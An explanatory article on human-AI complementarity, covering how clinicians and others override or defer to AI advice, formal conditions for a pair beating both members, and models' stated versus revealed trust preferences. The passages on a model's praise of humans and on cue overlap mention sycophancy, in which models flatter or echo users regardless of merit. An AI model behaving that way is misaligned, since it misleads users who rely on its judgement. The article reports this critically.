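# Human-AI complementarity and reciprocal admiration: how people and AI systems divide analytic and emotional work

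## What complementarity, reliance and reciprocal admiration mean

Human–AI complementarity occurs when a person and an AI system do better together than either would alone. Researchers in computer science, psychology and information systems study it mostly through experiments in which people make judgements, such as whether a hotel review is fake or what a medical scan shows, with and without AI help. Interest has since spread to writing, programming and research, and to emotional support, as people have begun to take personal troubles to chatbots.

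A human-AI pair is complementary when it performs better than either member does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call this synergy in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) call it complementary team performance in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, and Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) call it complementarity in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*.

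### Better than whom?

Suppose a person answers 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and an AI answers 80% correctly. The person then goes through the questions with the AI's answers in view and gets 77% right. Researchers call this augmentation because the person does better with the AI than alone. It is not complementarity, because the pair still scores three points below the AI alone, and anyone who only wanted correct answers should have used the AI's.

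Which comparison matters depends on whether full automation is an option. Vaccaro and colleagues note that augmentation is a sensible target where law, ethics or safety rules it out. They argue that in other settings, people who praise human–AI teams usually assume the team beats both members. But the combinations Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed did worse on average than the better member alone.

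Whether the pair scores 77% or 85% depends on reliance, meaning what the person does with the AI's advice, as distinct from what they think of it. If the person's errors and the AI's are independent, then out of 100 questions both are right on 56, both are wrong on 6, only the person is right on 14, and only the AI is right on 24. If the person changes nothing where the two agree, the pair's score depends on how the person handles the 38 disagreements. Someone who always picked the right side would score 94.

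The result would be 77 instead if, for example, the person stood firm on 11 of the 14 questions where the AI is wrong and followed it on 10 of the 24 where it is right. The 3 times the person gives in to wrong advice are overreliance, and the 14 times the person rejects right advice are underreliance.

The same disagreements also explain the three missing points. The person overruled the AI 25 times, and in 14 of those the AI had been right. This pair therefore lacks human correction, which requires the AI to be wrong more often than right when the person overrules it. The AI's answer prevailed 13 times, and in 10 of those the person had been wrong. The pair therefore shows algorithmic correction, which requires the person to be wrong more often than right when the AI's answer prevails. This accounts for the seven points gained over the person alone.

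In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) describe the ideal as appropriate reliance, in which a person gives up a wrong answer for the AI's right one and keeps a right answer when the AI's advice is wrong. They use "reliance" more narrowly than many writers do, only for cases where the final answer must be either the person's or the AI's. Complementarity allows an answer that neither started with. In an example from Hemmer and colleagues, a radiologist suspects a malignant tumour and the AI finds no cancer, but together they may conclude that the tumour is benign.

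Hemmer and colleagues illustrate this room for improvement with 25 hypothetical cases. The AI errs on 13 and the person on 15, but only 5 of those errors are shared. Always picking the right answer when either had it would avoid 8 of the AI's 13 errors; the other 5 need an answer that neither gave. The hypothetical team makes 9 errors. It corrects 3 of the AI's errors where the person was right and 3 where both were wrong, but it gets 2 cases wrong that the AI alone got right. The net gain is 4 out of a possible 13, or 31%, and an accuracy score alone wouldn't show the 2 new errors.

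Experiments score performance in different units (accuracy, size of error, marks for quality), so reviewers need a common scale. Vaccaro and colleagues use Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction because small samples tend to overstate differences. If scores in the 70-80-77 example had a standard deviation of ten points, *g* would be about 0.7 against the person alone and about −0.3 against the AI. Because the same experiment can yield a positive or negative *g* depending on the baseline, readers need to know which baseline was used.

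Ferrario and colleagues list several limits of this measure. It is relative, so an unskilled person and a poor AI can achieve complementarity by doing better together than either does alone, even if their joint performance is still poor. It requires known right answers, which become available only after the decision, if at all. An overall gain can hide losses for some subgroup of patients or defendants. The measure also ignores the resources the collaboration uses, so a one-point improvement counts even if it doubles a doctor's reading time.

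### Four ways of working together

In most experiments, a person makes the decision after getting advice from an AI. More than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues collected work this way, so much of what researchers know about "human–AI teams" is about how people take advice.

A rule can also combine the two judgements. For instance, the person and the AI each estimate the price of a house, and a formula averages the estimates, perhaps giving more weight to whichever has the better record. The person's opinion of the AI no longer matters much, because the formula sets the weights.

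Under a third arrangement, which computer scientists call deferral, a rule or an agent assigns each case to either the person or the AI to decide alone. An example would be hospital software that settles clear scans and passes doubtful ones to a radiologist. Vaccaro and colleagues found that only 3 of more than 100 experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of a task in advance.

The person may also be the one who assigns the work, which is different from taking advice. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied both in the same players. They ran 24 matches of a question-answering game in which 23 expert players teamed up with 16 AI agents. Players made 387 delegation choices, in which they decided whether to let an agent answer without knowing what it would say, and 1,440 adoption choices, in which they saw an agent's suggestion and decided what to do with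 it. A delegating player can judge only the agent's record and the type of question, whereas an adopting player can also judge the answer. The teams beat both the people alone and the AI alone, but they missed 3.9% of their chances to use a correct suggestion, and the AI misled them in 1.7%.

Finally, a person and an AI may work on one product, such as a report, a program or a picture. There may be no separate finished answers to compare, and it can be hard to tell who contributed what. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI agents, therefore separates three things that a single "level of automation" combines: how much of the task the AI carries out, how involved the person stays, and how much the AI directs the activity. Participants often wanted the AI to do large parts of a job while they kept authority over decisions that had consequences.

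### From Fitts's list to the broken leg

The question of who should do what is much older than modern AI. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the design of air navigation and traffic control, which included a list of eleven abilities in which either people or machines had the edge. de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint it. In paraphrase it runs:

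| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| detecting faint light or sound | responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| perceiving patterns of light or sound | repetitive, routine tasks |
| improvising and using flexible procedures | storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part when needed | deductive reasoning, including computation |
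| inductive reasoning | doing many different things at once |
| exercising judgement | |

Fitts and his co-authors cautioned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do, and machines have since caught up on several entries in the list's left-hand column.

The deeper objection, which de Winter and Dodou report from a long line of critics, is that the list compares people with machines when it should show how the two complement each other. The human-factors researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods went furthest, denying that people and computers have fixed strengths at all, because bringing in a machine changes the person's job and creates new weaknesses, often unforeseen ones. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough theory that captures the main regularity of automation: designers hand a function to the machine once the machine does it better. Both positions can be true,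 because the list suits assigning whole functions to either a person or a machine but offers little guidance when both judge the same case and disagree.

The psychologist Paul Meehl examined this situation in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He reviewed about twenty studies that compared the judgement of clinicians and other professionals with a simple statistical formula, on questions such as how a patient would fare or whether a parolee would reoffend. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the expert.

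Meehl also described a case in which the expert should overrule the formula. The formula gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday night, but the expert knows that the professor has just broken a leg, which the formula doesn't account for. Hemmer and colleagues would call this information asymmetry, where one party knows something the other does not. They distinguish it from capability asymmetry, where both have the same information but one uses it better. Either asymmetry can lead the two parties to make different errors, and choosing between their answers only helps if their errors differ.

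Many facts seem as decisive as a broken leg but aren't. In a 1957 paper, Meehl advised clinicians to override a formula when the facts were as plain as that, and otherwise very seldom. The person in the numerical example above overruled the AI too readily, and was wrong in 14 of 25 cases.

### Analytic and emotional labour

Analytic labour here means prediction, diagnosis, calculation, coding and research. Much of this work has a right answer, or at least a test it can pass or fail, so researchers can compare a person working alone, an AI working alone and the two working together fairly directly.

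The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term "emotional labour" in *The Managed Heart* (1983) for the paid work of managing one's own feelings and their outward display. Hochschild's best-known example is the flight attendant who has to stay warm towards a rude passenger. Hochschild called the same effort in private life "emotion work". People now also use "emotional labour" for understanding, comforting and responding to *other* people's feelings, paid or not. Only this wider sense fits a comparison with AI, because Hochschild's sense presupposes a worker with feelings to manage, and a chatbot can write a consoling message whether or not it has any.

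Empathy needs a similar division. Psychologists commonly separate understanding what another person feels (cognitive empathy), sharing the feeling (affective empathy), and caring about the person enough to want to help (empathic concern). A written reply can display understanding, and a reader can judge how well it does so, but the text is weak evidence of whether the writer shares the feeling or cares. People who rate an AI's message as more empathic than a person's are therefore rating the message rather than the writer.

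Such ratings also mix two effects, which a good experiment separates. The source effect is the difference due to who actually wrote the message, and the label effect is the difference due to who the reader is told wrote it. Complementarity also has to be measured differently here, because there is no correct answer to score comfort against. Researchers have to choose an outcome, such as whether the recipient feels heard or is less distressed a week later, and a human-AI pair may do better on one and worse on the other.

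### Reciprocal admiration as two sets of measurements

Researchers can measure how people rate and rely on AI, and how language models rate and follow human judgement. They have no standard questionnaire or test for "reciprocal admiration" between people and AI, and the phrase suggests a mutual feeling that nobody has shown to exist.

A person's rating of an AI may not match how much they rely on it. They may call it untrustworthy and still copy its answers. The word "trust" is ambiguous, because some studies use it for a questionnaire score and others for the weight a person gives to the AI's evidence. Algorithm aversion means giving the same advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more.

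For language models, the corresponding distinction is between stated and revealed preferences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) takes the terms from economics and marketing, where researchers had long noticed that people often say they prefer one thing and choose another. A model's stated preference is its answer to a general question, and its revealed preference is the pattern in its choices when prompts describe concrete situations.

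Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, measured both stated and revealed preferences. For the stated preference, they asked eight models to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm, from 1 to 100, on each of 27 tasks. For the revealed preference, they showed each model ten predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, together with the true outcomes, and asked it to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, so the correct bet was on the more accurate one. The models gave human experts higher trust ratings but tended to bet on the algorithms, so neither measure should be used as a substitute for the other.

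Bo and colleagues add that models do not hold beliefs and preferences in the way people do, and other work supports this caution. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), all 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of an impulsiveness scale, but most leaned towards the impulsive option in scenarios built from the same statements. The question format can also create an apparent preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends", and they gave these neutral answers to between 48.2% and 100% of stated-preference questions, depending on the model. A test that forced a choice between "human" and "algorithm" would have recorded each of those answers as a firm preference.

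A model's praise deserves at least as much caution. *Why AI Needs Us*, published by O'Reilly, presents an essay by Anthropic's model Claude on what AI lacks and why it needs people. The essay reads as a tribute, but Claude wrote it because the publisher Tim O'Reilly asked for an essay from the model's own point of view, after a long conversation with it about how humans and AI complement each other. The next morning he asked for a revision in light of some second thoughts. Because models respond to prompts and are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of the merits, their praise does not by itself show an attitude. An experimenter can separately test whether a model gives a person's judgement the weight it deserves by letting the person be right in some cases and wrong in others.

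## When a person and an AI together beat both alone

The pair in the earlier example beat the person but not the AI, because the person too often overruled the AI when it was right. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives the general condition a pair has to meet to beat both the person and the AI alone. The condition assumes nothing about how people reason or how the AI works. It uses three facts about each yes-or-no case: whether the person was right before seeing the AI's advice, whether the AI was right, and whether the final decision was right.

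### Eight patterns

Campagner and colleagues write each case as three digits, for the person, the AI and the final decision in that order. Each digit is 1 for right or 0 for wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. In pattern 101, for example, the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept their answer. The counts in this table come from two of the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed.

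| Pattern | What happened | Colorectal endoscopy | Knee MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Both were right, and so was the final decision | 6,464 | 947 |
| 101 | The person rightly overruled the AI | 954 | 202 |
| 010 | The person wrongly overruled the AI | 251 | 238 |
| 011 | The person rightly gave way to the AI | 827 | 46 |
| 100 | The person wrongly gave way to the AI | 540 | 21 |
| 001 | Both were wrong, but the person switched to the right answer | 245 | 1 |
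| 110 | Both were right, but the person switched to the wrong answer | 173 | 11 |
| 000 | Both were wrong, and so was the final decision | 1,126 | 82 |

In this notation, human correction holds when Pr(101) > Pr(010), meaning right overrides outnumber wrong ones. Algorithmic correction holds when Pr(011) > Pr(100), meaning right concessions outnumber wrong ones.

Suppose the person never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, so that 001 and 110 never occur. Theorem 1 states that the pair is then complementary exactly when human correction and algorithmic correction both hold. The reason is simple subtraction. The final decision is right in patterns 001, 011, 101 and 111, and the AI is right in 010, 011, 110 and 111. Subtracting one list from the other cancels 011 and 111, which leaves:

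Pr(final right) − Pr(AI right) = [Pr(101) − Pr(010)] − [Pr(110) − Pr(001)]

The same subtraction for the person gives:

Pr(final right) − Pr(person right) = [Pr(011) − Pr(100)] − [Pr(110) − Pr(001)]

If 001 and 110 never occur, the last bracket is zero, and the pair beats the AI through human correction and the person through algorithmic correction. Theorem 4 covers the general case, where people sometimes abandon an answer that they and the AI both gave. The pair is complementary exactly when both lines are above zero. Right overrides must therefore outnumber wrong overrides, and right concessions must outnumber wrong concessions, each by enough to cover any net loss from abandoning shared answers.

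If the person never departs from an answer they share with the AI, only human correction needs checking when the AI is more accurate, because a pair that beats the AI must also beat the person. When the person is more accurate, only algorithmic correction needs checking.

The two equations hold for any set of counts, so no data could have contradicted this theory, including the clinical cases that Campagner and colleagues describe as validating it. It remains unclear how often people meet the conditions and why they sometimes fail to.

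### Seven clinical studies

In all seven studies, clinicians first made a diagnosis unaided, then saw the AI's answer, then made a final decision. In the colorectal study, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of lesions using a real AI tool, with 10,580 decisions recorded. Alone, the endoscopists were right 8,131 times (77%) and the AI 7,715 times (73%). The final decision was right 8,490 times (80%).

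Endoscopists were right to override the AI 954 times and wrong 251 times, a net gain of 703. They were right to defer to it 827 times and wrong 540 times, a net gain of 287. When they changed an answer they had shared with the AI, the change helped 245 times and hurt 173 times, a net gain of 72. The final decisions therefore included 775 more correct ones than the AI's (703 + 72) and 359 more than the endoscopists' unaided decisions (287 + 72), the latter a gain of 3.4 percentage points.

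In the knee study, radiologists made 1,548 decisions with a simulated AI. Alone, the radiologists were right 76% of the time and the AI 80%. After seeing the AI's advice, the radiologists were right 77% of the time. They gained a little from the advice, rightly yielding to the AI 46 times and wrongly 21 times. But they rightly overruled it only 202 times and wrongly 238 times, and lost another 10 cases to second thoughts, so they finished with 46 fewer right answers than the AI.

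The full set looks like this, with right overrides and concessions before the slash and wrong ones after it:

| Study | AI | Person | AI alone | Final | Overrides | Concessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal lesions | real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |
| Spinal X-rays | real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
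| Small-bowel lesions, endoscopy | simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
| Risk of gut bleeding, endoscopy | simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Knee MRI | simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |

Three of the seven showed complementarity. Algorithmic correction held in all seven, but human correction failed in the other four. The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in those four and less accurate in the three that showed complementarity. Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap", in which an AI with a strong advantage can prevent complementarity because the person fails to spot the cases it gets wrong.

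In the four failures, the clinicians lost to the AI mainly because they relied on it too little. They held firm in 85% to 91% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, depending on the study, but followed the AI in only 16% to 41% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong. These counts go against the suggestion that people come to lean on a strong AI and stop correcting it.

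A better explanation starts with who is right when the person and the AI disagree. In the knee study, only the AI was right in 284 cases, and only the radiologist in 223. Someone who stuck to their own answer at the same rate in both groups would make more wrong overrides than right ones, as would happen whenever the AI is more accurate. If the person is more accurate, the same habit makes algorithmic correction fail instead. A person who can't tell who is mistaken in a disagreement therefore never achieves complementarity by choosing between the two answers, no matter how often they defer to the AI.

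Campagner and colleagues connect this ability to metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well someone's confidence tracks whether they are right. The radiologists showed little of it in their choices. They kept their own answer in 91% of disagreements when it was right and in 84% when it was wrong. The endoscopists did so in 64% and 23%, respectively. The radiologists would have slightly outperformed the AI if they had accepted its answer in 93 of the 284 disagreements where they were wrong, rather than in 46.

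Seven studies can't establish that a strong AI causes the failure, because they also differed in task, in clinicians, and in whether the AI was real or simulated. Both studies with a real AI succeeded, while four of the five with a simulated one failed. A simulated AI's mistakes may not resemble a working system's, and clinicians may find them harder to recognise.

The X-ray study had the largest gain, nine points over the better of the orthopaedists and the AI alone. The orthopaedists did lose some accuracy by abandoning answers they shared with the AI, since 16 of those answers were right and 10 were wrong. But that net loss of 6 hardly mattered, because when they disagreed with the AI, they rightly overrode it 36 more times than they wrongly did, and rightly deferred to it 33 more times than they wrongly did. The study used only 12 X-ray images, so the nine-point estimate is shaky.

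The colitis study shows that a pair can succeed even when the person relies on the AI rather poorly. Campagner and colleagues count reliance as appropriate when people accept right advice more often than they reject it, and reject wrong advice more often than they accept it. The clinicians accepted right advice that contradicted them 174 times and rejected it 345 times, yet the final decisions were better than those of the clinicians or the AI alone. Appropriate reliance also doesn't guarantee that the pair will beat the AI. Someone who accepts right advice 30 times and rejects it 25 times, and who rejects wrong advice 20 times and accepts it 10 times, meets both conditions but does worse than the AI, because they override it wrongly 25 times and rightly only 20 times.

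### Why two accuracy scores are not enough

If a person is right on 70 cases in 100 and an AI on 80, the AI's 20 errors might all fall among the person's 30. The person then can't correct any of them, so choosing between the two answers can't beat 80. With the same accuracy scores but no shared errors, a perfect chooser would get all 100 right.

Room for improvement doesn't guarantee improvement. Someone who always chose the right answer when either the person or the AI had it would have scored 95% in the knee study and 87% in the colorectal one. The radiologists had more room than the endoscopists to improve on the better of the two, but they didn't improve on it at all.

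In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that confidence alone can't reliably settle disagreements between a person and an AI, even when both are calibrated. A party is calibrated if, among the cases to which it assigns a 60% chance, 60% turn out positive, and likewise for other probabilities. The theorem concerns fixed rules that turn the two parties' probabilities into a yes or no. If such a rule never does worse than the *less* accurate party, it must always follow the same party, except when the other is completely certain. Averaging the probabilities or following the more confident party can therefore do worse than relying on the less accurate party alone.

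A small example built on their proof shows how this happens. Of 17 patients, 3 are ill. The person correctly rules out illness in 12 of the healthy patients but can't tell the other 2 from the 3 who are ill, so gives all 5 a 60% chance of illness. The AI rules out illness in those 2 but can't tell the other 12 healthy patients from the ill ones, so it gives all 15 a 20% chance. Both are calibrated, since 3 is 60% of 5 and 20% of 15.

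If the person calls a patient ill whenever they put the chance of illness above 50%, they get 15 of the 17 patients right. The AI calls nobody ill by the same rule and gets 14 right. For the three ill patients, the AI is 80% confident that they are healthy, while the person is only 60% confident that they are ill. Following whichever is more confident therefore misses all three and also gets 14 right. Averaging the two estimates gives these patients a 40% chance of illness, so it misses them too.

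If we add 17 similar patients with the roles reversed, the person and the AI each get 29 of the 34 right, and the rule gets 28, which is worse than both.

Someone who had seen enough outcomes would know that 60% from one party together with 20% from the other always meant illness, and would get all 34 right. The rule lacks information about how the two sets of predictions are related, and calibration alone can't supply it. Peng and colleagues identify two solutions. One is for the parties' predictions to be independent, which nobody can guarantee for a person and an AI. The other is to learn from a joint record of predictions and outcomes, as some deferral methods do.

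The exception for certainty suggests a modest division of work, in which one party decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. This is close to Meehl's advice about broken legs. Even 95% confidence isn't enough for a guarantee, because predictions made with that confidence may be right much less often when the other party disagrees.

The theorem concerns the worst case. A simple rule will fail on some possible set of cases, but it may do well on the ones a hospital actually sees. The theorem also applies only to yes-or-no accuracy. If the measure is squared error, averaging two probabilities never does worse than the worse party. Finally, the theorem covers only rules that use nothing but two numbers. A clinician who can also examine the patient has more information, which is why Campagner and colleagues let the final decision depend on the particular situation.

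### Errors in common

The more often a person and an AI make mistakes on the same cases, the fewer chances they have to correct each other. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, derive a threshold for the correlation between the two parties' errors. Above it, they argue, no rule that combines answers and confidence levels can beat the better party. The remaining disagreements come mostly from cases where both are close to guessing, so confidence does little to help choose between their answers.

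They tested the idea on 4,000 pairings of people with AI models that had classified the same images. Combining their answers by formula produced an average gain of 4.2% for pairs below the threshold and 0.3%, indistinguishable from zero, for pairs above it. Gains were also larger when one party's confidence tracked its accuracy much better than the other's.

The direction of this result is more trustworthy than the threshold. Guo and colleagues put the limit at a correlation of 0.8 for parties that are 80% accurate, but their approximate formula, which is for accuracies near 50%, gives 3.2 in that case, and a correlation can't exceed 1. The bounds also leave out discussion between the parties, which might produce an answer that neither had at first.

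Finding the same kinds of cases difficult hinders a person and an AI less than making mistakes on the same individual cases. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) show in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* that even if both do worse on the same kind of case, they can do better together than either does alone, provided their relative strengths differ enough. Suppose a person errs on 10% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones, and an AI errs on 20% and 30%. If the two kinds are equally common, each errs on 25% overall. Giving the easy cases to the person and the hard ones to the AI lowers the error rate to 20%.

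Shared errors matter even more when people don't know how good the AI is, which is common with language models that change every few months. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when such a person can still be sure of gaining from the AI's advice. They compare the assisted person with the same person alone, so their result is about augmentation, a low standard that still turns out to be hard to guarantee.

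A person who knew exactly how the AI's estimates related to the truth could benefit from any new information in them. Byun and Wilder assume the person knows only that the AI's estimates vary with the truth by at least some minimum amount. The cautious strategy is to subtract the part of the AI's estimate that the person's own estimate already predicts, and then move slightly in the direction of the remainder. If the person's and the AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the remainder carries information about the truth, and a small enough step in its direction improves the person's estimates on average. If the errors are positively correlated, the remainder may be uninformative or misleading.

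A guaranteed gain then requires

γ < δ × (the share of variation in the person's estimates that is noise)

where γ is the largest covariance between the two parties' errors that the person considers possible, and δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth. If half the variation in the person's estimates is noise, γ must be less than half of δ. For an expert with only a tenth, it must be less than a tenth of δ. The better the person, the less overlap in errors they can afford, and Byun and Wilder accordingly see reliance in this range as closer to automation than to complementarity.

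In one comparison of human and language-model predictions on forecasting and social-science questions, the errors were positively correlated. Prompting the model to look for factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it. Shared evidence can also be a problem. In the model from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), complementarity is possible over a narrower range of AI ability when people double-count the evidence they share with the AI.

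### Where different errors come from

Hemmer and colleagues trace useful differences between people and AI to two sources, information and capability, and ran an experiment on each. In the first, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses. The AI had learned from tables of addresses, sizes and numbers of rooms. About half the participants saw only these facts, and the others also saw a photograph of each house, which the AI never had.

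The AI alone was off by $163,080 on average. People without photographs were off by $251,282 alone and by $160,095 with the AI's advice, too close to the AI's error to count as a reliable improvement. People with photographs were off by $200,510 alone and by $148,009 with advice, clearly better than the AI. The photographs gave them information the AI didn't have, which was enough to improve on its estimates even though they were much less accurate than the AI when working alone.

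To study capability, Hemmer and colleagues had 144 people sort 15 distorted images into categories such as dog or car with the help of one of two AIs. One AI had ordinary training. They trained the other on people's answers as well as the correct labels, to encourage it to do well on images that people find hard. Each AI alone got 27% of the images wrong, and people alone got about 30% wrong. People working with the ordinary AI got 25% wrong, and those working with the other AI got 15% wrong.

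This is direct evidence that an AI's accuracy score alone can't predict the result, since the two groups' AIs scored practically the same. People could correct more of the complementary AI's errors, and they also achieved 89% of the possible gain from choosing between their own answer and the AI's, against 58% with the ordinary AI. However, Hemmer and colleagues chose the 15 images so that both AIs would score the same. On a larger set, the complementary AI made more errors, 34% against 27%, so designers may have to give up some accuracy to get an AI that works better with people.

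Both experiments also suggest that the dominance trap is not inevitable. In each, the AI was more accurate than unaided people, by a wide margin for house prices, yet people and AI together still did better than either alone.

### What a good score is evidence of

A pair can be complementary on average and still do worse on every case than whichever member was more accurate. Suppose a person's estimate is off by 0 on one case and by 4 on another, the AI's by 4 and then 0, and the pair's by 1 on both. The person and the AI are each off by 2 on average and the pair by only 1, so the pair is complementary. But in each case either the person or the AI had the exact answer, and the pair's estimate was less accurate.

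In *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario (2026) proposes a stricter test, which compares the pair's answer with the better of the person's and the AI's own answers on every case. A pair that only chooses between those two answers can never pass, because even a perfect choice only matches the better one. A pair estimating a price can pass when one guess is too high and the other too low, because an estimate between them can be closer to the true price than either.

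The colorectal endoscopists would fail this test, with 80% against the perfect chooser's 87%, but they still succeeded on the ordinary comparison of averages. A hospital needs that comparison to decide whether to use clinicians, an AI or both. The stricter test measures how much better the pair could do.

Neither comparison helps with the current case, because both require knowing the right answers. Ferrario and colleagues make this part of a broader objection from epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. A complementarity score summarises past cases. If a hospital's clinicians and AI did better together last year, that alone is no reason to expect the same result after a software update, a change in the kind of patient, or a change in clinicians' habits.

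In reply, Ferrario and colleagues draw on computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in accepting a computational process's output if the process is reliable for the task. They treat the person, the AI and their way of working together as one such process. Past complementarity is then evidence that the process is reliable, though later findings can overturn that conclusion. The evidence is stronger if the gain is large enough to matter, persists after updates and is achieved without exhausting the people involved. It also needs support from other measures, such as testing under the conditions of actual use, training people in how the AI fails, and monitoring after each change.

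On this view, complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. If an AI never erred, no pair could beat it, but a person who always followed it would be perfectly reliable. Two poor judges could do better together than either does alone and still be unreliable.

The reply addresses the objection by making a weaker claim about the score, but it remains somewhat unclear what complementarity adds to knowing the pair's accuracy. Ferrario and colleagues say complementarity is evidence that either party alone would have been less reliable. That helps a hospital decide whether to keep both, but a patient deciding whether to accept a diagnosis has more use for the pair's error rate on similar patients.

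Collecting the evidence is also harder than checking an AI's accuracy, because someone has to record the person's answer before the advice arrives, the AI's answer, the final decision and the correct answer once it is known. The seven clinical studies did this by having every clinician commit to a diagnosis first. Their results therefore apply to that way of working, and clinicians who see the AI's answer before forming their own may handle disagreements differently.

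## How people weigh AI advice against their own evidence

The override counts in the clinical studies show when clinicians sided with the AI, but not why. The reason depends partly on how much weight people give the AI's evidence and partly on whether they notice that they already have some of it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a doctor who has read a patient's test results and then sees an AI recommendation that already takes those results into account. A doctor who treats the recommendation as new evidence counts the results twice, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

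Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model a yes-or-no decision using both the weight a person gives AI advice and double-counting. The model predicts when AI advice makes a person more or less accurate, and when the AI would do better alone.

### Cues, overlap and trust

The model treats evidence as a pool of cues, small pieces of information that each lean towards yes or no. For a physics question, a cue might be a relevant principle or a resemblance to an earlier problem. The person and the AI each have some of the cues, and they may have some in common. Each cue is a noisy measurement from a normal distribution (a bell curve) whose centre depends on the right answer. A large number of cues taken together seldom mislead, even though any single one easily can.

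Each party adds up its cues to get its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of yes to the chance of no. Zero means the evidence is evenly balanced, and a positive number favours yes. A party's capability, τ, is its number of cues times the strength of one cue. If yes and no are equally likely at the outset, a party deciding alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. A capability of 1 gives 76.0% accuracy, and 0.5 gives 69.1%.

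Overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If the AI has ten cues and the person has nine of them, λ is 0.9. If the AI picks up more cues at random from the pool that the person's cues also come from, the expected overlap stays the same, because it equals the share of that pool that the person has. Training an AI on cases that people get wrong could reduce overlap, while a sycophantic model that repeats the user's view would increase it.

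Two further numbers describe the person. Awareness, α, is the fraction of the true overlap that the person perceives, from 0 for someone who treats the AI's evidence as independent to 1 for someone who sees the overlap correctly. Trust, β, is a multiplier on the AI's evidence. At 1 the person takes it at face value, and below 1 they shrink it towards fifty-fifty. Trust in this sense differs from a questionnaire rating and from the person's opinion of the AI's ability. A calibrated AI's stated probability already reflects its ability, so a weak AI will mostly report figures near 50%.

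The person multiplies their own log-odds by a weight w_H and the AI's by a weight w_A, adds the two, and answers yes if the total is positive. The weights are

w_H = (τ_H − ατ_Aλ) / (τ_H − α²τ_Aλ²)

w_A = β × τ_H(1 − αλ) / (τ_H − α²τ_Aλ²)

where the subscripts stand for human and AI. Someone who ignores overlap (α = 0) gives their own evidence a weight of 1 and the AI's a weight of β. When α and β are both 1, the weights are the best possible ones, and Kong and colleagues call such a person Bayes-rational. The resulting accuracy is

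Φ( (w_H τ_H + w_A τ_A) / √(2(w_H² τ_H + w_A² τ_A + 2w_H w_A τ_A λ)) )

The top of the fraction is how strongly the combined evidence favours the right answer on average, and the bottom is how much that evidence varies from case to case. For given weights, overlap affects only the last term on the bottom, because counting a cue twice also counts its error twice.

### Why less trust can help

Suppose the person has 20 cues and a capability of 1, and the AI has 10 cues and a capability of 0.5. The table shows how often the person is right after seeing the AI's advice. In the two middle columns, the person ignores overlap.

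| Overlap | Full weight on the AI | Weight of 0.3 | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.7% | 78.7% | 80.7% |
| 0.5 | 77.3% | 77.2% | 77.5% |
| 0.9 | 75.3% | 76.1% | 76.1% |

With no overlap, treating the AI's evidence as independent is correct, and the person gains almost five points over their unaided 76.0%. At an overlap of 0.9, the same habit leaves them slightly worse off than they would be without the advice, because they act as if they had 30 cues when they have 21 and have counted 9 of them twice. Cutting the weight on the AI to 0.3 brings them back to about 76.1%. They still don't see the overlap, but the lower weight reduces the error from double-counting.

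The damage occurs when the person and the AI disagree. Suppose the nine shared cues add up to +1.2, the person's other eleven add up to −1.7, and the AI's one new cue is +0.1. The person's total is −0.5, so they would answer no. The AI's total is +1.3, so it would answer yes. Adding the two totals at full weight counts the shared cues twice and gives +0.8, which flips the person's answer to yes. Counting every cue once gives −0.4, which supports no. With a weight of 0.3 on the AI's total, the sum is −0.11, and the person correctly stays with no.

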